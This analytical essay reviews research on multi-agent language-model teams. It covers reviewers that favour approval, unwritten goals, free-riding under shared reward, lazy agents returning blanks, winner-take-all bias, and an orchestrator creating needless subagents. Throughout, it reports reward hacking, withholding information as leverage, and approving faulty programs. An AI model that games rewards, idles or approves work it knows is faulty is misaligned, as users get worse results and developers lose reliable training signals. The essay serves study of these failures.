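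This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the reviewer learned to favor approval, since it had what it needed to recognize that the answer was wrong. But its instructions were to rate the collaboration, and a team can collaborate well and still get the answer wrong.

### What the repaired runs have in common

Some of the repairs that Ye and colleagues publish have little to do with goals. One team was asked for the three most common types of chest pain in a dataset and answered with abbreviations, which the judging model marked wrong. After feedback, the team listed the same three types in a different order with their full names, and the judge accepted the answer. In a chemistry problem, AEA-4B's feedback criticised an agent's statement that no heat is exchanged in an adiabatic process, but also described the statement as correct. The team's next answer was right. In a third case,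 a run counted the paths across a grid correctly and self-reflection identified no errors, but the second attempt got the count wrong. These changes may come from the judge's strictness or from variation between attempts.

Several controls address this concern. Across four benchmarks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points when it tried again, 0.5 with self-reflection, 1.3 with a generic message and 7.1 with AEA-4B. Ye and colleagues call these figures reductions in decisive errors, but they match the average gains in accuracy and aren't a separate count of how often agents erred. More than half of AEA-4B's gain comes from AIME 2024, where the agents went from 7 correct answers to 12.

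They also compared the remedy with spending more computation on a single agent. The team with feedback used about 12,100 tokens per problem, while taking the best of 15 attempts by the single agent used about 14,250. The team scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 against the single agent's 30.0, and 35.0 on DataBench against 33.0. In the main results, however, the same team scored 31.2 on DataBench, which would put it behind the single agent.

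In another analysis, feedback helped larger teams more. It added 5.5 points with two or three agents, 11.1 with four or five, and 16.7 with six or more. The largest group contained only six tasks, so its gain is one more correct answer. The orchestrator also chose the number of agents and may have assigned more to harder problems, so the lower scores of larger teams don't show that additional agents caused the failures.

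Ye and colleagues limit their claims to failures caused by agents misunderstanding their roles, and exclude those caused by weak models, badly divided tasks or faulty tools. They say that the Bayesian model describes observable behaviour, not what happens inside a language model. The language models they tested as teams date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may interpret a short role description better.

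### Separating a goal from a lack of information

Ye and colleagues use the results of their remedy to derive a rule for diagnosing failures. If feedback repairs a run, they conclude that the agent was able to do the work but had too little evidence about what its role valued. If the run still fails, they conclude that the agent probably lacked the ability. This rule overlooks agents that understand their role but lack a fact about the task. In one repaired geometry problem, an agent learned from the feedback that it had not checked its coordinates against two distances given in the question. This feedback helped with the mathematics, so even an agent with the right values could have used it.

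Giving reviewers of the bank-statement program different feedback could help separate the two explanations. Some would learn only about values, for example that a missed fault is far worse for the user than a delay. Others would learn only a fact, such as that the two banks write dates differently. If the feedback about values led reviewers to test more and find more faults, that would support Ye and colleagues. If only the fact helped, a lack of information would be the better explanation.

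The other approach is to hold the information fixed and vary what the agent stands to gain. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with single models. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, to find out which ones each model preferred. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would bring about a stated outcome if the entry won. Only that outcome varied for a given task. A panel of other models compared the entries without being shown the promised outcomes.

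Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written under instructions that stressed the importance of doing well won 76.8 per cent. The models had therefore not been doing their best by default, and the judges could recognise better work, but the promise of a preferred outcome did not produce it.

This counts against the idea that models work harder for whatever they say they prefer. It is weaker evidence against Ye and colleagues' theory, because a tendency to give short answers could be a habit that never appears in a ranking of outcomes. Their theory also doesn't easily explain why telling a model to try hard improved its work. It implies that feedback can reduce errors only if it carries new information about the best action, and this instruction carries hardly any. Their derivation shows that new information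 lowers the minimum error rate, but an agent that makes poor use of what it already knows can improve without new information.

Stated incentives may also be too weak to reveal a goal. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that telling a model it will be graded does little unless the task's actual payoffs change too. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, as models' self-reported motivation correlated strongly with their effort and performance and shifted in response to encouraging or discouraging prompts. But a model might report more motivation for tasks it is good at, so the correlation alone doesn't show that motivation causes effort.

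### When sharing costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closer to testing an unwritten goal in a team. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. A copy neither gained nor lost anything by sending a piece, and all the copies were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A program following the obvious policy completed 204 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

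To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the program's result, so it could ask for information and submit tasks well enough. When the system made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached 15 per cent. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, although the game had no market and the instructions gave it no such goal. Of its recorded thoughts, 39 per cent explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage.

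Yadav and colleagues then changed the instructions and the payoff separately. Spelling out the best policy raised o3's output by 83 per cent, while giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared raised it by 191 per cent. GPT-5-mini gained more from the instructions (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent). So o3's failure seems to have had more to do with the weak incentive to share, and GPT-5-mini's with not putting the general instruction into practice. But the bonus also signals that the designers want sharing, so its effect isn't purely one of incentive.

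Some of the apparent withholding may have occurred because o3-mini had trouble with the number of automatic requests. In ordinary play, it answered about 95 per cent of requests, but when the system made the requests, the team managed only 17 per cent of the program's result. A model with a goal of withholding information should have withheld it in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared almost everything when the system made the requests, so if general training produces an unwritten goal here, it does not produce the same one in every model.

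### Steady errors and erratic ones

An agent that pursues a wrong goal should err in the same direction on most runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by splitting a model's error into squared bias, which reflects how far its average result is from the target, and variance, which reflects how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose a program needs ten tests. A reviewer that always runs four has a squared bias of 36 and no variance. A reviewer that runs four half the time and ten the other half averages seven, so its squared bias and variance are both 9, and half of its error comes from inconsistency.

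Across several benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistency made up a larger share of models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions. They tested single models, but workflows also involve long sequences of actions, so some failures that seem to come from a hidden preference may be erratic. In Ye and colleagues' study, teams gave noticeably different answers when they repeated a task, and feedback from AEA-4B halved that variation. Even a consistent error doesn't prove there is a goal, since a reviewer that never receives the second bank's statements will miss the same fault every time.

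Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that many combinations of a goal and a way of planning produce exactly the same behaviour. A reviewer that approves a faulty program may want correct programs but be bad at finding faults, or it may want quick approvals and be good at getting them. They also showed that choosing the simplest combination does not reliably identify the true one, and that observing the agent in more situations does not solve the problem without some assumption about how it plans.

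An experiment could test whether reviewers approve faulty programs because they lack information or because approval is rewarded. Reviewers would receive the same faulty program in four conditions, with or without a note about the date formats, and with a reward either for every approval or only for correct verdicts. If the note helped and the type of reward made no difference, the reviewers had probably lacked information. If reviewers with the note still approved the program more often when every approval was rewarded, the reward was influencing their verdicts. That would only show that they respond to a stated reward. Evidence for an unwritten goal would have to come from a further group who had the note, received no reward, and still consistently approved programs that they could show to be faulty when asked directly. These conclusions assume that the reward doesn't affect the reviewers'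 ability to find the fault, which the experimenters could check by asking reviewers in every condition to locate it.

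## When does a shared reward make it pay to do little?

Developers can also train a workflow's agents together, most simply by giving every agent the same score for the team's result. This shared reward could encourage free-riding, in which an agent withholds effort because it benefits from the others' effort anyway. The free-rider argument comes from economics and assumes that the agents divide a fixed return and that each loses something by making an effort. Neither assumption holds automatically for language models in training.

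### Four agents and one return

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which nobody can observe how hard a member works, so pay can depend only on what the team produces. Suppose each of four agents can make an effort that costs 4 and raises the team's return by 10. If all four work and split the return of 40 equally, each receives 10 and keeps 6. If one agent stops working, the return falls to 30 and each share to 7.5. The agent that stopped saves the 4 and ends up 1.5 better off, while its colleagues lose 2.5 each. Stopping benefits each agent whatever the others do, so all four stop and the team produces nothing. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, writes that a shirker "receives the full benefit of his diminished effort", while all the agents share the cost.

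An unequal split does not help. The return falls from 40 to 30 whichever agent shirks, and nobody can tell which one did. To deter all four, the rule must therefore cut every agent's reward by at least 4 when the return is 30. Those cuts total at least 16, but the amount to share out has fallen by only 10.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof, uses the same step for the general case, where an agent can choose any level of effort. At the efficient level, a little more effort adds exactly as much to the return as it costs the agent. To deter n agents from shirking slightly, a rule would therefore have to cut total pay by about n times the resulting fall in the return. No rule that pays out the whole return can do this for a team of two or more.

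When each agent either works fully or not at all, a small enough team can avoid the problem. Two agents would each give up 4 in effort to gain 5, so both would work, while three would each gain only 3.33 and stop. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer observes only their joint output.

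Holmstrom's solution is to stop paying out the whole return. The four agents could agree to receive 9 each if the return reaches 40 and nothing otherwise. If the other three work, the fourth keeps 5 by working and gets nothing by shirking. But an agent that works alone raises the return only to 10 and receives nothing, so the team can also get stuck with nobody working. And if the return is 30, all four would rather cancel the agreement and share the money. An outsider with a claim to that money could hold them to the agreement, but Rasmusen points out that this outsider would gain whenever the team fell short. He also shows that Holmstrom's result requires agents who value money linearly. If they dislike risk enough, or the possible punishments are large enough, a rule that punishes agents at random after a shortfall can make them all work without discarding any of the return.

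### Copying a reward costs nothing

The agents would also work if each received the full 10 that its effort adds, because 10 is more than 4. One way to arrange this is to give every agent the team's whole return. A firm would have to pay out 160 from a return of 40 to do this, but a training procedure can copy the same number to all four agents, as shared reward does. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) distinguishes the shares of a divided reward, which must add up to the reward, from the signals that train the agents, which need not.

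Dividing the reward by four would not bring the free-rider problem back by itself. An agent that gained 2.5 from useful work, and lost no reward by doing it, would still earn more by working. Writing a longer answer uses the developer's computing time, but it does not lower the model's reward unless the designers subtract something for it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train teams of language models, lists free-riding among the main risks of shared reward. Zhang describes it as one agent contributing almost nothing and receiving the same credit as the rest. Equal credit alone doesn't make doing little the better choice, because an agent whose work would have raised the team's score loses reward by not doing it. Why agents still end up doing little depends on how they learn and what else enters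 their reward.

### One agent's part in a noisy score

In the kind of training that Ben-Gal and Tong analyse, the procedure updates agent i along

Ψ_i × X_i.

Ψ_i is the direction in which to change agent i's weights to make the output it just produced more likely, and X_i is the reward it receives. Under shared reward, X_i is the team's reward G for every agent, so each agent's update, averaged over many runs, points in the direction that most increases the team's expected reward.

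In any single run, however, G also depends on everyone else. A reviewer can get a low reward even if it tested carefully, because the coder could not fix the program, or a high reward even if it tested nothing, because the program happened to be right. Suppose an agent's effort adds 10 to G, and each colleague independently adds 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. One colleague's contribution then has a variance of 25, so the total from three colleagues has a variance of 75 and the total from nine has a variance of 225. An agent in a team of ten therefore needs three times as many runs as one in a team of four to learn, with the same precision, how much its own effort matters.

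In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues use the term "spurious rewards" for rewards that come from teammates' unobserved behaviour. They cite a 1998 study by Claus and Boutilier in which two agents with only three actions each failed to learn a simple joint task. Neither agent could tell its partner's experiments from randomness in the environment.

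Long runs weaken the signal further. Zhang notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 system runs teams of agents for up to 1,500 steps. One message explaining why a plan won't work may turn such a run from failure into success, but a single reward for the whole team gives that message the same credit as routine messages.

Noise alone doesn't push an agent towards idleness, since it distorts the agent's updates towards more work as often as towards less. But if the agent starts out doing little, noise can obscure the signal it needs to learn to do more.

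The team's scores also cannot show whether this has happened. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and the same distribution of rewards even though one agent's output affects the expected reward in only one of them. For example, two agents might each pick 0 or 1 at random. One system uses the first agent's number as the team's reward, and the other uses the second agent's. In both systems, the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so telling them apart requires records that pair each reward with what each agent did.

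### How the lazy agent got its name

Well before developers built teams from language models, Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds to earn a single team reward. When one learner controlled both agents, it settled on poor policies in which one agent was active and the other was "lazy". The researchers' explanation is that one agent finds a useful policy while the other still has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. These attempts hinder the first agent and lower the team's reward, so training discourages them.

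An example credited to Hausknecht (2016) involves two footballers whose team reward is the number of goals. If the stronger player scores with half of its shots and the weaker player with a tenth, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average for each shot the weaker player takes in place of the stronger one. The weaker player learns not to shoot and so never gets the practice that might have made it a good scorer.

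Effort carries no penalty in this example. The team may do worse than two well-trained players would, but if the designers want goals, nobody has gained reward in a way that undermines that aim. The problem is therefore a failure of learning rather than reward hacking, even though the weaker player would look like a shirker in a recording of the match. In their abstract, Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problem to agents seeing only part of their surroundings. That may make it worse, but the problem in the football example would still arise if both players could see the whole pitch.

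Their own method learns to split the team's predicted future reward, Q, into one part for each agent:

Q ≈ Q₁ + Q₂.

Each part depends only on what that agent has seen and done. Across seven tasks, versions of this method did much better than agents that each learned directly from the team's reward, and better than a single learner that chose both agents' actions.

The method did not always prevent laziness. In a task called Fetch, agents earned the team 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back. The best plan was for one agent to pick up an object while the other brought one back. On a map with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy when the two had separate networks. When they shared one network and each received a label for its role, they learned the task perfectly. With a shared network, whatever one agent learns is immediately available to the other.

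Many language-model teams also use one model in several roles, which may give them similar protection, though training a separate version for each role could remove it. Zhang treats free-riding in language-model teams as the direct counterpart of the lazy-agent problem, but the name covers cases with different causes. An agent may be idle because its early attempts did harm, because the other agents left it nothing useful to do, or because effort lowered its own reward.

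### When effort has a price

Designers can penalize effort by subtracting something from an agent's reward for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, each turn it takes, or each second it runs. Suppose the reviewer in the bank-statement team can use 1,000 tokens on tests, which raises the chance of a correct final program from 70 to 90 per cent. If the team gets a reward of 1 for a correct program, the tests raise its expected reward by 0.2. The reviewer then does best by testing if the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, but by skipping the tests if the penalty is 0.3.

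Skipping them is sensible if 1,000 tokens really are worth 0.3 of a correct program to the user. If they are worth only 0.05, the reviewer earns a higher reward by giving the user a worse result, which is reward hacking. Unlike in Holmstrom's teams, every agent here receives the full benefit of its work. The problem is that the designers set the penalty for effort too high.

The effect of a token penalty also depends on whose tokens it counts. The planner might save 200 tokens by leaving out its note about the two date formats, and the coder might then spend 2,000 tokens working them out. If each agent is penalized only for its own tokens, the planner gains by leaving out the note as long as the coder eventually gets the dates right, whereas a penalty on the whole team's tokens would lower the planner's reward for leaving it out.

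An agent also learns more easily from a penalty on its own tokens than from the benefit of testing. The penalty depends only on the agent's output, while the benefit appears in a shared score that also varies with chance in every other agent's work. If the penalty is set correctly, the average update still favours testing, but a short training run could teach the reviewer to be brief before it has enough evidence that testing is worth the extra tokens.

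### Rewarding only the agent whose work is used

Developers could try to avoid the noise by rewarding agents individually. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse one way of doing this in routed teams, where several agents each propose an answer and a program called a router picks one. This method, winner-take-all, rewards only the agent whose answer the router picked.

In the paper's example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's answer 20 per cent of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is how much the expected reward would fall if the router could use only agent 2's answer.

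| Who is correct | Average shared reward | Average winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's reward equals its own contribution plus what it takes from agent 2. When both agents are correct, the team would do just as well without agent 1, but agent 1 still receives a reward of 0.8.

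Their theorem extends this from pay to training. Write U_i for the reward that agent i expects to earn from being picked. The team's expected reward, J, is the sum of these amounts over all agents. Winner-take-all moves agent i's weights in the direction that increases U_i, when they should move in the direction that increases J. The difference between the two directions, which is the bias of winner-take-all, is

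−∇_i (sum of U_j over all other agents j),

where ∇_i means the direction in agent i's weights that raises the quantity in brackets fastest. So the bias consists of whatever agent i takes from its competitors. Training can reward an agent for making its answers more attractive to the router even when a competitor's answer was equally good. The bias disappears if the router ignores the answers, for instance by picking at random, because no agent can then affect another's chance of being picked.

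In eight small systems whose gradients could be calculated exactly, winner-take-all always ended with a lower team reward than shared reward. Measurements on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model answering school mathematics problems, did not establish the bias statistically. The theorem guarantees the bias whenever an agent's output shifts reward away from its competitors in a way that training can pick up, but the size of the bias in a realistic team is uncertain.

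Winner-take-all rewards can also leave an agent undertrained. In the example, agent 2 receives a reward on at most one task in five, so it has fewer chances to learn from its successes. To reduce noise without adding this bias, Ben-Gal and Tong propose contribution signals, which take the shared reward and subtract a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output.

### Work that is easy to count

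Another option is to reward each agent for some measure of its own work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows what can go wrong when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure. In its main model, a worker's cost depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a stronger incentive for one task draws attention away from the others. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more but at lower quality, or take less care of shared machines.

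Critics of proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina passed test answers to her geography students to improve her own performance rating.

A similar problem arises when a reviewer is scored on approvals per hour. Suppose a fifth of programs are faulty. In an hour, the reviewer can glance at 20 programs, notice one of the four faulty ones and approve the other 19, or it can test five thoroughly, find the one faulty program and approve the other four. If a correct program is worth 1 to the user and a faulty one is worth −10, the 19 approvals are worth 16 − 30, or −14, while the four are worth 4. The reviewer can raise its count to 20 by also approving the program it knows to be faulty, since a rejection earns nothing.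 The reviewer may be working constantly, so a check for idle agents would not find the problem.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best response can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. This works for people only if they still do the job reasonably well without a bonus. The counterpart in training would be a constant reward, which on average would leave the reviewer's weights unchanged, so it would keep its existing habits, good or bad.

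They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, which is easier to apply. One agent could run the tests, with a strong reward for reporting the results correctly, and another could judge whether the program does what the user asked. The reward for testing would then not draw the second agent's attention away from its harder task.

Wang and Huang, whose model of effort builds on this work, argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that affect one another. If all the tools affect one another, four tools give 10 things to check and ten tools give 55. Developers who can run two checks per tool would cover 8 of the 10 but only 20 of the 55. The same reasoning might apply to hand-offs between agents if every agent exchanges work with every other. In a pipeline, each agent passes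 its work only to the next, so the number of hand-offs grows no faster than the team.

### When one agent is enough

Sometimes an agent should do nothing. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a team, and any member can finish it alone with 4 units of effort, measured on the same scale. The team nets 6 if one agent does the job but only 2 if two do, because the second agent spends 4 units of effort without adding to the shared reward. It is therefore efficient for the second agent to stay idle, and penalizing it would only produce wasted work.

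The arrangement fails when the agents leave the job to one another. Suppose two agents cannot communicate and each decides at random whether to work. They are in balance when each works 60 per cent of the time, because the 40 per cent chance that the other is idle makes working worth an average of 4, exactly its cost. Both are then idle 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the balance is at about 26 per cent each, and the job goes undone 29 per cent of the time, even though each agent would receive the full 10 if it were done. Assigning the job to one agent would solve this coordination failure. Similarly, in one of Sunehag and colleagues' tasks, two agents had to pass each other in narrow corridors, and agents that shared a network did better when each had a role label.

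An agent's own points do not show whether it is idle. In another of their tasks, apples earned points and lemons lost them, and both counted ten times as much for one agent as for the other. The less sensitive agent helped the team most by eating the lemons that blocked the way, losing 1 point for each, and leaving the apples to its partner. Judged by its own score, it would seem to harm the team, although its partner depended on it to clear the way.

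An idle agent harms the user if its work would have been worth more than it cost. Suppose a fifth of programs are faulty and the first reviewer finds 90 per cent of the faults, so 2 per cent of all programs reach the user with a fault. A second reviewer, equally good and independent, would cut this to 0.2 per cent. If its tests cost 1 per program and a missed fault costs the user 20, the second review saves 0.36 per program on average, which is less than the tests cost, so the second reviewer should stay idle. If a missed fault costs 100, the review saves 1.8, and idleness harms the user. Two copies of one model would save less, because they share errors.

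If the team's reward comes only from an automatic test on a few sample files, faults in other files do not lower it. With even a small penalty on tokens, both reviewers can then learn to skip their tests, and the user receives faulty programs that those tests would have caught.

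## What happens when language models are trained as a team?

A shared reward gives each agent only a noisy signal about its own work, but it doesn't by itself make idling advantageous. In one experiment that trained language models with such a reward, an agent came to leave nearly all the work to its partner. In another, an orchestrator instead created subagents it didn't need. A third, much larger experiment trained every agent on the same reward, and its teams still improved.

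### A partner that returned blanks

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A meta-thinking agent plans, sets intermediate goals and decides when to stop, while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

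An earlier method, ReMA, trains the pair on the final answer alone. The pair attempts each question several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and half of the attempts are right, a right attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, before any rescaling. Every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it.

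The trained reasoning agent often returned a blank, or summarised or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written. One might expect taking turns to discourage this laziness, because a useless message can mislead every message after it.

In one run, the agents were asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The meta-thinking agent noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent an empty reply. The meta-thinking agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. In a pair trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, the meta-thinking agent asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoning agent found both pairs and reached the right answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

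In the failed run, the meta-thinking agent had already done the whole calculation, so its partner could only check it. Sharing one network had helped against laziness in Sunehag and colleagues' grid worlds, but it didn't prevent laziness here. A shared network can give both agents the ability to do the work, but one can still finish it before the other has a turn.

### Hiding a message to measure its influence

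To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues hide a message from the model and observe how its predictions for the next message change. A language model chooses each word by giving different weights to the earlier words in the conversation, a mechanism called attention. The researchers block all attention to one agent's message and compare the model's predictions for the following message with and without the block. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

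D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next word in the two conditions.

Suppose the model gives "1,260" a probability of 90 per cent and "2,520" 10 per cent when the message is visible. If hiding the message changes both to 50 per cent, D is about 0.37. If hiding it changes them only to 88 and 12 per cent, D is about 0.002, so the message had little effect on these probabilities.

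Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As the researchers trained a pair based on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew. This is good evidence that the division of work changed, because the researchers compared the same model at different points in training.

However, an influential message isn't necessarily useful. A wrong count of the letters could change the next message a lot. A careful check that finds no mistake might change it very little, because the meta-thinking agent would have continued the same way without it. A low score can therefore come from a sound check as well as from a blank or a copy. Laziness is the more likely explanation because the transcripts contain blanks and copies.

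### Did the laziness do any harm?

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0 per cent and the trained pair 74.4 per cent, a difference of three problems. This could be due to chance, since a pair that solves 75 per cent of such problems on average would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on a set of 500. Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as a fall in performance that came with the laziness.

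New instructions raised the trained pair's score to 75.6 per cent and narrowed the gap in influence between the agents. They barred the reasoning agent from giving empty or trivial replies and the meta-thinking agent from working out the final answer itself. The second rule left the reasoning agent more to do, which may be why it contributed more. The trained pair again solved three more problems than the untrained pair. Zhang and colleagues' own training method reached 78.4 per cent in this comparison, solving 20 more problems than ordinary training.

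Ordinary team training produced different results on other problems. The table shows percentage scores, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems, for models of three sizes.

| Model size | One agent, trained | Pair, untrained | Pair, ordinary training | Pair, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

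Ordinary training improved the pair at every model size, even though the reasoning agent in the 7-billion-parameter model came to produce almost no output. The best evidence of harm is that the trained pair still did worse than one agent trained alone. For the largest model, that gap is only 0.8 points, and one of the seven problem sets is so small, at 30 problems, that a single problem in it moves the average by about half a point.

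Ordinary training could also break down. The 7-billion-parameter pair's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened after only 20. Training stayed stable in both cases under the new method. Laziness may have contributed to the breakdown, but the new method changes several things at once, so its stability doesn't show that laziness was the cause.

### Does training favour short runs?

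Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail in how ReMA adds up its updates. A run with six turns has more text to learn from than a run with two, so it would have more weight in training if every turn counted equally. To prevent this, the method divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run:

update for one turn = (contribution of that turn) / (number of turns).

Suppose two runs start with the same message and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter run and 1/6 in the longer one. With the same advantage and similar contributions, a turn in the shorter run therefore receives three times the update. In general, the shorter run has the larger update unless the longer run's contribution, before the division, is larger by a factor greater than the ratio of their lengths.

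If a blank reply leads to a short run, a real attempt leads to a long one, and both runs succeed, training raises the probability of the blank reply more. If both runs fail, the advantage is negative, and dividing by two instead of six makes the penalty for each turn three times as large. Training therefore discourages the short failure more strongly. Zhang and colleagues claim that the bias favours short runs in this case too, because the shorter one "is penalized less", but that contradicts their own formula.

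Successes and failures can cancel out. Suppose the reasoning agent is equally likely to return a blank, which gives a two-turn run, or to do some work, which gives a six-turn run, and that both kinds of run succeed half the time. The update for a blank is then +0.25 after a success and −0.25 after a failure, while the updates for real work are +0.083 and −0.083. Both average zero, so dividing by the number of turns favours neither.

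If blanks succeed in 40 per cent of runs and real work in 60 per cent, a blank averages −0.05 and real work +0.017. Training now discourages blanks, and the division strengthens that effect. The division would help blanks if they succeeded more often than the average run. This could easily happen, because the meta-thinking agent may tend to finish early when it has already found the right answer. The division would also help any reply whose successful runs are short and whose failed runs are long, because the successes would then have more weight.

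As evidence for their explanation, Zhang and colleagues report that runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other runs during the first 20 training steps. But if the meta-thinking agent solved the problem in its first message, the run would also be short and its partner would have nothing to do. To show that the division caused the laziness, they would also need to compare how often the short and long runs succeeded.

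The meta-thinking agent determines the number of turns by deciding when to stop, and it learns when to stop only from the reward for the final answer. The survey by Zhang (a different author), which covers work up to May 2026, found no method that explicitly trains this decision.

### What the repair changed

Zhang and colleagues change the training by removing the division by the number of turns, rewarding messages for their influence on the next step, and letting the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again.

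For the second change, they need to estimate each message's influence, but hiding a message in a single run would be unreliable because the result depends so much on its exact wording. Instead, they use another model to group messages with nearly the same meaning across many runs, and average the influence within each group. They then multiply this influence score by 0.1 and add it to the advantage.

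The paper's formulas give influence the wrong sign. The paper defines influence as the log probability of the next message with the earlier one hidden, minus its log probability with the earlier one visible. A helpful message makes the next one more likely, so this difference is negative, and adding it to the advantage would penalise helpful messages. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since both agents' influence rose under the method.

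When the agents exchange more messages, the reasoning agent can get stuck on an early mistake. Restarts address this problem. To score a restart, the researchers hide the reasoning agent's earlier replies and measure how this changes the model's confidence in its final answer. The restart earns a reward if the model becomes more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

They then removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model's training. The table gives the resulting scores in per cent, with ReMA for comparison.

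| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No reward for influence | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |

Removing any of the three changes lowered all four scores, though each 6.7-point drop on AIME amounts to only two problems. The reward for influence seems to matter most. But the table shows accuracy, not how much each agent contributed, so it can't establish which change reduced the laziness. The full method also started with an advantage, because its model first learned from examples in which GPT-4o had added wrong steps followed by a restart.

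Influence is also a proxy that an agent could game. The reasoning agent could raise its score with surprising or mistaken statements, since these change what comes next. The reward for a correct final answer discourages this, and the low weight on influence limits how much an agent could gain.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with a different remedy, having a second model score the quality of the mathematics in every turn. Training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, but they support that only by citing earlier work and don't show replies that scored well without helping. Another possible explanation is that the formula they give adds each turn's score to the importance ratio, not to the reward. This ratio compares the probability of a text under the current model with its probability under the earlier version that wrote it, and training relies on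 the ratio staying close to 1. Adding a score to it could make training unstable even if no agent had learned to game the score.

### Orchestrators that hire too many subagents

An orchestrator can game its reward by appearing to delegate. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained a model, the orchestrator, to divide a task among subagents working in parallel. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies from earlier in training, and the orchestrator treated their results like any other outside information.

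The developers kept the subagents fixed partly because it is hard to judge each subagent's work from a final score. Fixed subagents can't learn to be lazy from the team's reward, but they also can't learn to do their part better, and they keep any habits they already had.

The orchestrator still had to learn when to delegate. Its reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

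The first part was meant to prevent what the developers call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. This can happen when its first attempts at delegating go badly and working alone earns more reward. It would then rarely delegate, and so never learn to do it well.

The bonus led to the opposite problem. An orchestrator could collect it by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The developers call this spurious parallelism and describe it as reward hacking. The second part of the reward, for finished subtasks, is meant to prevent it.

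An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of the reward interact. Suppose each subagent adds 0.04 to the reward, up to a limit of ten subagents, and the share of finished subtasks has a weight of 0.4. The last column shows the reward that remains once both weights have fallen to zero.

| What the orchestrator does | Quality of result | With bonus only | With bonus and finish rate | Quality alone |
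|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Creates four useful subagents, all of which finish | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
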